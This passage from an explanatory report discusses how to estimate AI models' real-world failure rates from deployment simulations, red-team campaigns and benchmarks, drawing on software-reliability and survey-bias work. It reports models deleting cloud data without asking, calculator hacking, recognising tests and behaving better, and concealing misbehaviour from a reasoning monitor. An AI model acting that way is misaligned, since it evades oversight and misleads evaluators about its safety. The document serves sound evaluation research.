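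OpenAI has since used the method in its system card for GPT-5.6, which included simulations of ChatGPT and internal traffic, and in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 attempts by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact 95% intervals are 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were selected.

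Astra may have had fewer serious flags partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 42.6% of cases, fewer than in the earlier study, and Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which partly addresses this concern. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could be due to worse detection. OpenAI adds that the tasks came from its own employees and that the result does not directly measure safety for outside users.

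### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Academics and government institutes cannot sample a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat. Its makers offered free access to two older ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 and published a million conversations from users who consented.

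Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They compared the results in 19 categories with rates from OpenAI's private traffic. With a sample of this size, one flagged reply corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The old conversations predicted current failure rates better than one might expect. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real use, for failures whose frequencies ranged over four orders of magnitude. When given these conversations, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in deployment, although the models originally used in them did not have this fault. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44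 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, WildChat also correctly identified which would have the lower rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

If 10 of 100,000 WildChat replies are failures, the exact 95% interval is 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll's record of errors implies a much wider range, about 0.9 to 110 per 100,000, which is a factor of 11 in either direction. An outside evaluator could use the wider range to tell a very rare failure from a common one, but not to certify that a rate is below a precise limit.

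The method was least accurate for the six categories most tied to agents and tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles a long task. Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty.

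WildChat is useful to outsiders mainly because they can run the same conversations on models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 prompts and GPT-5.4 as a judge to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be picking up ordinary faults such as excessive compliance, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Nobody has yet checked WildChat's predictions against another company's private traffic.

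### New uses and adapting attackers

A new model can change what people ask for. If it can manage a bank account and its predecessor could not, past conversations will contain few requests to do so. Suppose the simulation forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 replies, and the forecast is exactly right for every old kind of request. If 1% of future requests are of a new kind on which the model fails 1% of the time, the overall rate will be

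0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199

or about 20 per 100,000, twice the forecast. No number of past conversations would reveal this. Williams and colleagues accept the point. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, and warn against reading them as evidence that the method would survive a sudden change in what models can do. Their suggestion of using the most recent traffic helps with gradual trends and seasonal changes, but not with a use that does not exist yet.

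Attackers are a harder case because they adapt to the model. The sampled conversations contain attacks that people aimed at the old model. If the developer has trained the candidate to resist those attacks, the simulation will show a low failure rate, but real attackers will look for new ones that work. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's actual rates from 7 to 21 days after release, so their comparison would miss an attack that took two months to find and spread.

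The simulation also stops after one reply, whereas an attacker who is refused will often rephrase the request. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is reasonable evidence about the average user, but persistent attackers are probably too small a share of traffic to affect that comparison much. Some of them may also use temporary chats or direct access, both of which the sample excludes.

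### Harms too rare to sample

According to OpenAI's announcement, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The study's limit for new kinds of misbehaviour was higher, at about 1 in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 real conversations, and they needed a true rate of about 1 in 35,000 to be confident of that many occurrences. They found no new misbehaviour at or above that rate in GPT-5.4, but this conclusion depends on the audit catching everything that occurred at least 10 times. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour in GPT-5.1.

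Severe harms can matter at much lower rates. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. If it includes none, the exact 95% interval extends to 3.7 per million, 37 times the true rate. A service with a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 such failures in that time.

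They propose stratified sampling, with extra draws from the dangerous conversations. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations concern hazardous chemistry, and that the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of these and on nothing else. The overall rate is again 1 in 10 million. If the developer draws 100,000 conversations at random from the chemistry group, it can expect 10 failures. Multiplying the observed failure rate by 0.001 then gives an unbiased estimate of the rate across all traffic. A uniform sample would need 100 million conversations to produce as many failures.

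Stratified sampling requires a reliable way to recognise the dangerous group and enough past conversations in it. It also requires some random sampling outside the group, or the developer will miss failures in places it thought were safe. Williams and colleagues say that even stratified sampling would not be enough when a new ability creates a danger that no past message would trigger, and they recommend other tests aimed directly at such risks.

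## The view that adversarial testing searches for failures and does not estimate a rate

A random sample of past messages will rarely include a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, and it can't include an attack that nobody has invented yet. Red-teamers look for both, so they choose the prompts they think are most likely to make the model fail. On this view, the prompts are unrepresentative by design, and anyone who treats 6 failures in 400 prompts as a flawed survey of user requests has misunderstood the exercise.

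Chouldechova and colleagues criticise how researchers compare attack success rates, but they exempt this kind of red-teaming. They describe it as a type of "existence proof", in which researchers find examples of bad behaviour, sometimes of kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to measure how common such behaviour is.

### What one failure proves

If a model has given working instructions for a weapon even once, it is able to give them, no matter how the testers chose the prompt. This conclusion does require the judge to have graded the response correctly, because a response can look harmful but be useless.

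In a July 2026 paper from APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, Kaur expresses this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a procedure has a 5% chance of reporting a failure in a model that is incapable of it. Kaur then gives a reproduced finding a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20 to 1 in favour of the model being capable of the failure. If experts read the transcript and agree that the response is harmful, the chance of a false report falls below 5% and the ratio rises.

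Reproducing a failure can take many attempts. If a prompt draws a harmful response on 1% of attempts, there is a 90% chance that ten more attempts will produce no harmful response. Testers need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

One failure doesn't show how often failures occur, and counting distinct weaknesses instead of failed prompts doesn't help much. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, observe that programmers identify a "fault" by the change that removes it, and that different teams make different changes. If one developer fixes six failures with a single round of training and another needs three separate filters, the first would count one weakness and the second three from the same red-team result.

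### Attackers who adapt

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to measure security the way engineers measure reliability, with a security breach in place of a failure. A reliability figure always refers to a particular pattern of use. They concluded that security never has a fixed pattern, because attackers learn, abandoning methods that no longer look promising and inventing ones that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. The deployment distribution P therefore depends partly on the model's defences.

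Their proposal is to measure effort instead of time:

R(e) = Pr(E > e)

Here E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, and R(e) is the probability that the system withstands effort e. Effort can include money, time, skill and practice on other systems. A red-team report using this measure might give the probability that a skilled attacker has not breached the system after 40 hours. For a developer worried about determined attackers, that is more useful than the share of 400 prompts that caused a failure.

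An attacker's chance of success may change as effort grows. An attacker who guesses among 1,000 passwords without repeating any has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess, and a 1 in 100 chance on the next guess after 900 wrong ones. But if attackers try their best ideas first, their chances fall. Littlewood and colleagues leave open which tendency is stronger and whether the two cancel out.

They also doubt that these difficulties are decisive. An owner who faces many attackers who each make a small effort in turn may see breaches at a roughly steady rate. That probably describes everyday abuse of a popular chatbot fairly well, and a developer can measure such abuse by sampling. It describes new attacks poorly, because once someone has found a vulnerability, many more breaches can follow with little effort. So the argument that there is no stable distribution to sample is strong for new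 attacks but weak for routine misuse.

### The older dispute about testing software

Software engineers argued for decades about whether to test programs on typical inputs or on difficult ones. Musa and Ackerman (1989) recommend typical inputs in *Quantifying Software Validation*. Testers first write down the operational profile, a list of the inputs the program will receive and how often each occurs, and then select test cases in the same proportions. The results can support a claim such as "with a stated level of confidence, this program has at least a 99.5% chance of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failing". Musa and Ackerman consider finding the inputs that cause failures to be outside the scope of reliability measurement. Another practical advantage, according to Musa (1993) in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, is that if a deadline cuts testing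 short, the most-used functions will already have had the most testing.

Musa and Ackerman allow testers to speed up testing by avoiding repetitive cases, provided they correct for it. In their example, failures occur twice as often in the test as they would in use, so they halve the measured rate. A red-team failure rate could be converted in the same way if the developer knew the right factor. OpenAI's figures for hate imply a factor of about 146 for one model, but the factor could differ for the next model.

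Most companies preferred to test with difficult inputs, which Frankl and colleagues call debug testing. They call the alternative operational testing. The Cleanroom development method generally did without debug testing, and a critic accused Cleanroom of creating false confidence. Frankl and colleagues tried to settle the matter by calculating the failure rate that remains after testers have fixed everything they found.

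Suppose a program has a single weakness that makes a fraction f of ordinary uses fail, and each debug test has a probability d of triggering it. After T tests, the expected remaining failure rate is

Operational testing: f × (1 − f)^T

Debug testing: f × (1 − d)^T

Debug testing is more likely than operational testing to find a weakness whenever d, the chance that a debug test triggers it, is larger than f, the chance that an operational test does. This is the best argument for red-teaming. For example, if a weakness affects 1 use in 10,000 and a skilled tester triggers it with 1 prompt in 100, then 400 debug tests have a 98% chance of finding it and 400 operational tests have a 4% chance.

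The advantage of debug testing is less certain when there are several weaknesses. In one of their examples, a program has a large weakness that affects 1% of uses and five small ones that affect 0.1% each, so 1.5% of uses fail. The goal is to reduce this to 1% with six tests. Operational testing has a 9% chance of finding any weakness and a 6% chance of reaching the goal. Debug testers aim one test at each weakness, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. They find at least one weakness 97% of the time but reach the goal only 4% of the time, because they usually miss the large weakness and at least one small one. If they were certain to hit all five small ones, they would always reach the goal.

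A red team can therefore produce a long list of failures whose repair makes little difference to users. In this example, a failure's importance depends only on how often it occurs. But someone worried about weapons instructions would reasonably want even a rare weakness fixed, and Frankl and colleagues note that one can repeat the analysis for a single level of severity.

When a program is already very reliable, operational tests almost never reveal a failure, so debug testing is the only way to improve it further. But debug testing can't demonstrate the reliability it achieves, because the chance of a failure in such a test "bears no necessary relation" to the chance of one in use. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test, and *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) treats them as complementary.

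### What a clean result shows

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs". Taken strictly, this would mean a search that finds nothing is uninformative. Kaur argues that such a search can be informative, and calculates how informative it is.

Suppose none of 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, makes a model fail. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a 5% probability:

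(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 0.57%

This is a limit on the failure rate under Q, and it relies on the same background assumptions as the exact interval. It also allows for many failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

To measure how far a result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares an unsafe model, with failure rate p, to a safer one that fails half as often. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

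[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Its base-2 logarithm, without the minus sign, gives the evidence for the safer model in bits. These bits compare two hypotheses, so they are not interchangeable with S-values, which measure the information against a single test model. The results for 520 prompts are:

| Failure rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the safer model | 2.77 bits for the safer model |
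| 0.5% and 0.25% | 1.88 bits for the safer model | 0.88 bits for the safer model |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the safer model | 0.63 bits for the unsafe model |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the safer model | 0.96 bits for the unsafe model |

Each prompt that the model passes adds a small amount of evidence, κ bits, for the safer model. Each failure adds 1 bit for the unsafe model, which is twice as likely to fail. If the model passes all 520 prompts, the evidence for the safer model totals 520κ bits. If it fails one and passes 519, the net evidence for the unsafe model is 1 − 519κ bits. These amounts are equal when κ is 1/1039, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.13% for the unsafe model.

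Kaur concludes that above this rate, about 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. That is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure can also favour the safer model. At a rate of 1%, an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 tests, so one failure is evidence for the safer model. A clean result outweighs a failure that points to the unsafe model only when the rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

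The crossing point also depends on the hypotheses. If the safer model failed a tenth as often instead of half as often, the crossing point would be about 0.25%. If "safe" meant that the model never fails in this way, one genuine failure would prove it unsafe. The existence proof relies on this definition, which is more appropriate for weapons instructions than for rude remarks.

Clean results provide much less evidence as failures become rarer. In Kaur's comparison, changing the odds by a factor of ten requires a model to pass 458 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. A stricter judge could also help by counting borderline responses as failures, which makes failures more common, but the result would then apply to that broader kind of failure.

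### Why success against safe models matters

The same calculation works for adaptive campaigns. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in a model that is acceptably safe. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the probability of this result is (1 − q₁)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − q₀)^n for the safe one. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the evidence for safety:

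n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits

If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a campaign that finds no failure provides log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, of evidence that the model is safe. A benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to provide as much evidence.

Suppose instead that the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. One clean campaign then provides log₂(0.15/0.1), or 0.58 bits, of evidence that the model is safe, and five provide 2.92 bits. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is 10% after one clean campaign of the earlier kind and about 12% after five of this kind. If the two success rates were equal, a clean campaign would provide no evidence.

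Kaur's numbers are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't make a search informative, whether or not it finds a failure. A finding from the first kind of campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is unsafe, and one from the second kind provides only 0.08 bits. The second finding still proves that the failure is possible, but most acceptable models would have failed too.

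Bertolino and Strigini study a similar question for ordinary software in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*. They relate how much trust is justified when a program passes its tests to the chance that testing would have revealed faults if the program had any.

### Why a campaign is one trial

In the formula, n is the number of campaigns, because an adaptive campaign counts as one trial. Treating the 100 prompts of a single campaign as 100 trials would raise the evidence from 3.17 bits to 317, enough to overcome any reasonable doubt. Kaur considers this miscounting the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

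Even separate campaigns may not be independent. Suppose a team's methods always expose nine out of ten unsafe models but never the tenth, which has a different kind of weakness. Suppose they also always find a failure in one out of ten safe models but never in the rest. The success rates are again 90% and 10%, and the first clean campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence. But every later campaign by that team against the same model will also be clean, so five campaigns still provide only 3.17 bits, not the 15.85 that the formula gives. A second team would add evidence only if it used different methods.

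Kaur argues that if a model can detect when it is being tested and follows a single strategy of behaving well in every test, that strategy limits the total evidence that testers can gather, however many campaigns they run.

The assumption of a constant rate causes trouble in automated software testing too. Fuzzing tools generate huge numbers of inputs to try to crash a program. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that the next input will reach program behaviour that no earlier input reached. This probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug, so testers can stop when it is low enough. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for tools that learn from earlier inputs, because the chance of finding a given error rises as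 the tool learns. A tester who relies on these estimators may stop when the campaign needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

Red-teamers also learn during a campaign, so they face the same problem. They also can't rely on code coverage, the fuzzing tester's main aid, to show which behaviours they haven't yet seen, because a language model runs essentially the same code for harmless and harmful requests. Treating the whole campaign as one trial removes the need to assume a constant rate within it, but we must still assume that every campaign has the same chance of success.

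### Why a control model is needed

Nobody can estimate q₁ from a search that found nothing, because the target may be safe or the testers may be bad at finding its weaknesses. To tell which, the evaluator needs to run the same procedure on a control model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

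Suppose independent campaigns find the weakness in 9 of 10 runs on the control. The exact 95% interval for q₁ is 55% to 99.7%. If q₀ is 10%, one clean campaign against the target could provide between 1 and 8.5 bits of evidence. So even if adversarial testing does not estimate a failure rate, interpreting a clean search requires a rate. That rate is clearly defined as how often this procedure succeeds against this control. An evaluator can also repeat the procedure, whereas nobody can sample from an imaginary population of prompts.

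The control's weakness has to be about as hard to find as the target's. A version of the model from before safety training would be a convenient control, but its weakness would probably be too easy to find. If the real success rate against an unsafe version of the target were 50% instead of 90%, a clean campaign would provide 0.85 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Testers will also overestimate the success rate if the target, but not the control, behaves better when it detects a test.

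Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when no estimate is available, which gives a lower limit on the evidence from a clean campaign.

### Whether to publish percentages

A developer who holds this view consistently has little reason to publish "1.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.55% to 3.24%" for an adaptive search. The same model might have shown 2 failures in 400 if the testers had moved on after their first success with each weakness, or 40 if they had kept trying variations.

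The developer should still publish the counts, the number of separate campaigns, the effort that went into each and the results on controls. For example:

*Five teams worked separately for 40 hours each and found no failure of this kind. Ten other teams used the same methods on a control model that has the weakness, and nine found it. We don't know how often these methods succeed against acceptably safe models.*

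The last sentence shows that readers cannot yet calculate how strong the evidence is. They can still see that the testers could find the weakness, which they couldn't learn from "0 failures in 2,000 prompts".

Percentages are still useful for checking a fix on the same list of prompts before and after. If the failure rate drops from 60% to 2%, the fix worked on those prompts, but a new search could still find failures. Developers have to apply this view to good results as well as bad ones. If a developer dismisses a 40% attack success rate because its testers were unusually skilled, it can't present a 1.5% rate from another search as the risk to users.

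## How far the deployment rate can lie from the test rate, and what can be checked

A low failure rate under the test distribution, Q, puts no upper limit on the failure rate under the deployment distribution, P, unless some assumption links the two. Kaur proves this with a counterexample. Suppose a model fails on every input in some region A and on nothing else, and that A has almost no probability under Q but nearly all of it under P. A test of ordinary size will probably find no failures, but the model will fail almost every time someone uses it.

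Suppose a model always fails when a message has a file attached, and otherwise fails on 1.5% of messages. Testers who send 400 typed prompts without attachments can expect 6 failures, which gives a confidence interval of 0.55% to 3.24%. That interval may be right for typed prompts, but if 95% of users' messages have a file attached, the deployment failure rate is about 95%. The deployment rate can also be lower than the test rate. If all 6 failures came instead from prompts written in a cipher that no user sends, and the model handles everything else, the deployment failure rate is zero.

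Most people would dismiss both stories because of what they know about models and users, but the 400 results don't rule out either one. An evaluator who wants to put bounds on the deployment rate has to add that outside knowledge as an assumption, preferably as a number that other people can dispute.

### Two ways to put a number on the link

One option is to limit how much more common any kind of input can be in deployment than in the test. Let x be a kind of input and h(x) the probability that the model fails on it. If P(x) is never more than M times Q(x), then

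rate under P = Σ P(x) h(x) ≤ M × Σ Q(x) h(x) = M × rate under Q

With M = 10, the upper end of the interval for 6 failures in 400 rises from 3.24% to 32%. With M = 31, it reaches 100%, so the test no longer puts an upper limit on the deployment failure rate.

M is infinite if users send any kind of input that the test leaves out. HarmBench contains no requests for recipes, for example, so M is infinite when deployment includes everything a chatbot receives. An evaluator might still use M for attacks alone. Harassment makes up 25 of HarmBench's 400 items, or 6.25%. If 60% of real attacks were attempts at harassment, M would be at least 60/6.25, or 9.6.

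The kinds also have to be narrow enough for h(x) to be the same in the test and in use. "Harassment" is probably too broad, because testers pick harassment prompts that they expect to work. Narrower kinds solve this problem, but 400 prompts can include only a few of them, and users will send many that the test lacks.

The M bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the inputs the model fails on are the ones that become more common. Red-teamers expect the opposite. If the test includes every kind of input that users send, the exact relation is

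rate under P = K × rate under Q

where K is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the failures in the test. If the six failing prompts are of kinds that are each a hundredth as common in use as in the test, K is 0.01 and the deployment rate is 0.015%. OpenAI's figures for its challenging prompts about hate correspond to a K of about 1/146.

The other option is to admit that the test says nothing about most inputs. Suppose a share w of deployment inputs resembles the test prompts closely enough to fail at the same rate, q, and that the rest fail at some rate r. Then

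rate under P = w × q + (1 − w) × r

If w is 1%, one input in a hundred is an attack like the testers' own. Given the interval for q, these attacks contribute between 0.0055% and 0.032% to the deployment rate. The remaining 99% of inputs contribute 0.99 × r, and the red-team test did not measure r. The table shows the upper limit on the deployment rate under different assumptions about r, for the original test and for one with four times as many prompts.

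| Assumed limit on r | Upper limit, 6 failures in 400 | Upper limit, 24 failures in 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.03% | 99.02% |
| 1% | 1.02% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.131% | 0.121% |
| 0.01% | 0.042% | 0.032% |

The limit changes by a factor of more than 2,000 from the top of a column to the bottom. Quadrupling the number of prompts barely changes it unless r is already known to be very small. The red-team test accounts for most of the upper limit only in the last row.

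The evidence for that last row has to come from ordinary inputs. By Kaur's arithmetic, a developer would need to test about 30,000 of them, drawn at random, and see no failures to rule out an r above 0.01% with 95% confidence. The value of w needs evidence too, because if attacks like the testers' made up 5% of inputs instead of 1%, the limit in the last row would rise from 0.042% to 0.17%.

### Manski's bounds and Greenland's bias analysis

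The first row of the table uses a method that the economist Charles Manski developed for surveys with missing answers. Suppose 70% of people answer a survey, and 60% of those say yes. The people who did not answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the share of the whole population that would say yes is between 42% and 72%. The 30-point gap equals the share of people who did not answer, and surveying more people at the same response rate would not shrink it. In the red-team example, the missing answers are the 99% of inputs unlike the test prompts, so the gap is 99 points.

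Manski recommends starting from these worst-case bounds and adding assumptions one at a time, so readers can see what each one contributes. He also warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Under this approach, a developer who reports a limit of 0.042% would also report the worst-case limit of 99% and say that the difference comes from assuming that r is at most 0.01%.

Greenland's quantitative bias analysis requires more judgement but gives a more useful range. The analyst lists the ways the study could be wrong, expresses each as a number, and gives each number a range or a probability distribution based on outside evidence. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these distributions and recalculates the result.

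Suppose a test finds 6 failures in 400 prompts (1.5%), and an evaluator thinks K is probably around 1/100 and is 95% sure that it is between 1/1,000 and 1/10. If uncertainty about K and sampling error both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the deployment rate is about 0.0013% to 0.18%. Without sampling error, the range would still be 0.0015% to 0.15%, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from K.

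The range is only as reliable as the evaluator's opinion about K. Someone who thinks users will find more effective attacks than the testers did would choose a larger K and get a higher range. If the report states K, people who disagree about it can see that this is why their ranges differ, which they can't do if the report gives only 0.55% to 3.24% and leaves the value of K to the reader.

### Why more prompts do not close the gap

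Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error that results when people enter a data set by some route other than a random draw:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across the population. The correlation between being in the sample and the value of that quantity is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of an average.

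Even a tiny ρ can cause a large error. In a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning his voters were very slightly less likely to be recorded as such. The survey had 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, so the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, about 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.06 points. A random sample of 400 people would have been as accurate on average as the survey.

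The same arithmetic applies to test prompts that a developer picks from its logs. Suppose a service received 100 million messages last month and the model failed on 10,000 of them, or 0.01%. Testers search the logs for messages likely to cause trouble and choose 400, of which 6 fail. The test rate is 150 times the true rate, yet ρ is only about 0.003. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that a random draw keeps ρ close to 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. In this example, 1/√N is 0.0001. Meng measures accuracy by mean squared error, and by that measure the 400 chosen messages give a worse estimate of the overall failure rate than one message drawn at random.

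If the testers chose 40,000 messages in the same way and 600 failed, the interval would narrow to about 1.4% to 1.6%, but the true rate would still be 0.01%. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of the 2024 US election, derives the general result that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size if the sample is a constant share of the population and ρ does not change.

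Meng's identity requires the sample to be part of the population, because ρ compares the members that entered the sample with those that did not. Messages from the logs meet this condition, but prompts that testers invented do not, because users never sent them. For invented prompts, ρ is undefined, and there is no comparable formula for the gap between the test rate and the deployment rate. The identity also assumes that the recorded values are correct, which for a failure rate means that the judge makes no errors.

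### What happened with vaccination surveys

Large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination can be checked for accuracy, because health authorities also counted the people who had received a dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared the surveys with that count for American adults. By May 2021, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 overstated it by 14. The usual formula gives margins of error of about 0.2 and 0.4 points for samples of these sizes. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully, estimated the share well.

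The pattern was similar in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys, whose typical weekly samples were 25,000 and 2,700. The larger survey was wrong by 37 points on average and the smaller by 14. The paper also notes that nobody can estimate the data defect correlation from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people it left out. The researchers could calculate it only because they had the official count.

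Even the direction of the error can change, as it did in German vaccination surveys. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate for adults under 60. Seven of the eight that began before July 2021 underestimated the rate, while most of the later ones overestimated it. Using the earlier errors to correct the later surveys would have made them less accurate. A developer who estimates K from one release and applies it to the next takes the same risk.

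Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defend the Facebook survey, which their research group helped to run. They argue that it served its intended purposes well, that Meng's framework is relevant only to estimating a population figure, and that the framework leaves out measurement error. The survey was still a poor estimate of how many people were vaccinated, but they make a fair point that the data have other uses. Red-team results, likewise, can still be used to compare two versions of a model.

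### What evaluators can check, and when

Reading the interval unconditionally means doubting every assumption behind it, including that the prompts were selected at random. That assumption links the test rate to the deployment rate, but it is too broad to check all at once. It has several parts, and evaluators can check some of them earlier than others.

| Part of the assumption | When evaluators can check it | How they can check it |
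|---|---|---|
| The test uses the product's standing instructions, tools and settings | Before release | Compare the two set-ups |
| The judge is as accurate on test responses as on responses to users | Before release | Have people grade random samples of both |
| Each kind of input has the same weight in the test as in past use | Before release, if a similar product exists | Compare the prompts with a random sample of logs |
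| Within each kind, test prompts cause failures as often as past users' inputs | Before release, if a similar product exists | Run the new model on both |
| The model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test | Partly before release | Make the test more realistic, or suppress the recognition, and see whether behaviour changes |
| Future users will send what past users sent | After release | Draw a new random sample |
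| Attackers will not find better methods | After release, for the attacks that the developer detects | Monitor use and investigate incidents |
| Inputs that nobody monitors fail as often as the rest | Never | |
| There are no harmful responses of a kind that the judge and its human checkers both miss | Never | |

The top row is easy to check but can easily be neglected. The set-up alone caused Claude Fable 5.1's elevenfold difference in failure rate between direct access and Anthropic's website. Checking the judge deserves more effort than it usually gets. For *Beyond AUROC*, a study of attack detectors, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) read 40 responses that HarmBench's grading had counted as harmful, and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of harm that someone could act on. If a judge counts responses as harmful that readily on red-team prompts but is stricter on ordinary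 ones, or the reverse, the test rate and the deployment rate measure different things even when the prompts match.

Checks on the third and fourth rows require logs, which outside evaluators rarely have. They can compare benchmark prompts with public conversations instead.

### How similar benchmarks are to real queries

Kaur used two measures of similarity to compare AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One compares the distinctive words in two texts. The other uses a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

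| | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either measure, benchmark prompts resemble each other more than three times as much as they resemble real queries. Some of this gap is to be expected, because people ask chatbots about so many subjects that two random real queries would probably have little in common either. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that these benchmarks are a fair sample of ordinary use.

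Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as either was from the real queries, and concludes that together they do not determine a deployment distribution. Close agreement between them might have hinted at a common target.

None of this shows how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains mostly ordinary conversations, and Kaur notes that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to attack traffic, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, including attacks in other languages, in code and as role-play. Kaur knows of no such public collection and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

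A similarity score can't be converted into M or K. Adding a few odd characters to a request can turn a refusal into a harmful answer while leaving the similarity score almost unchanged. Two requests can also look very different and both be harmless. Evaluators have to run the system on both sets of inputs to learn how the failure rate changes between them.

### Error rates on curated and real prompts

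Tehabsim and colleagues did this for programs that use a language model's internal signals to detect attacks. These detectors score each prompt and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set thresholds that would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users.

The share of harmless prompts that the main detector wrongly flagged rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the error rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of five detection methods and four models.

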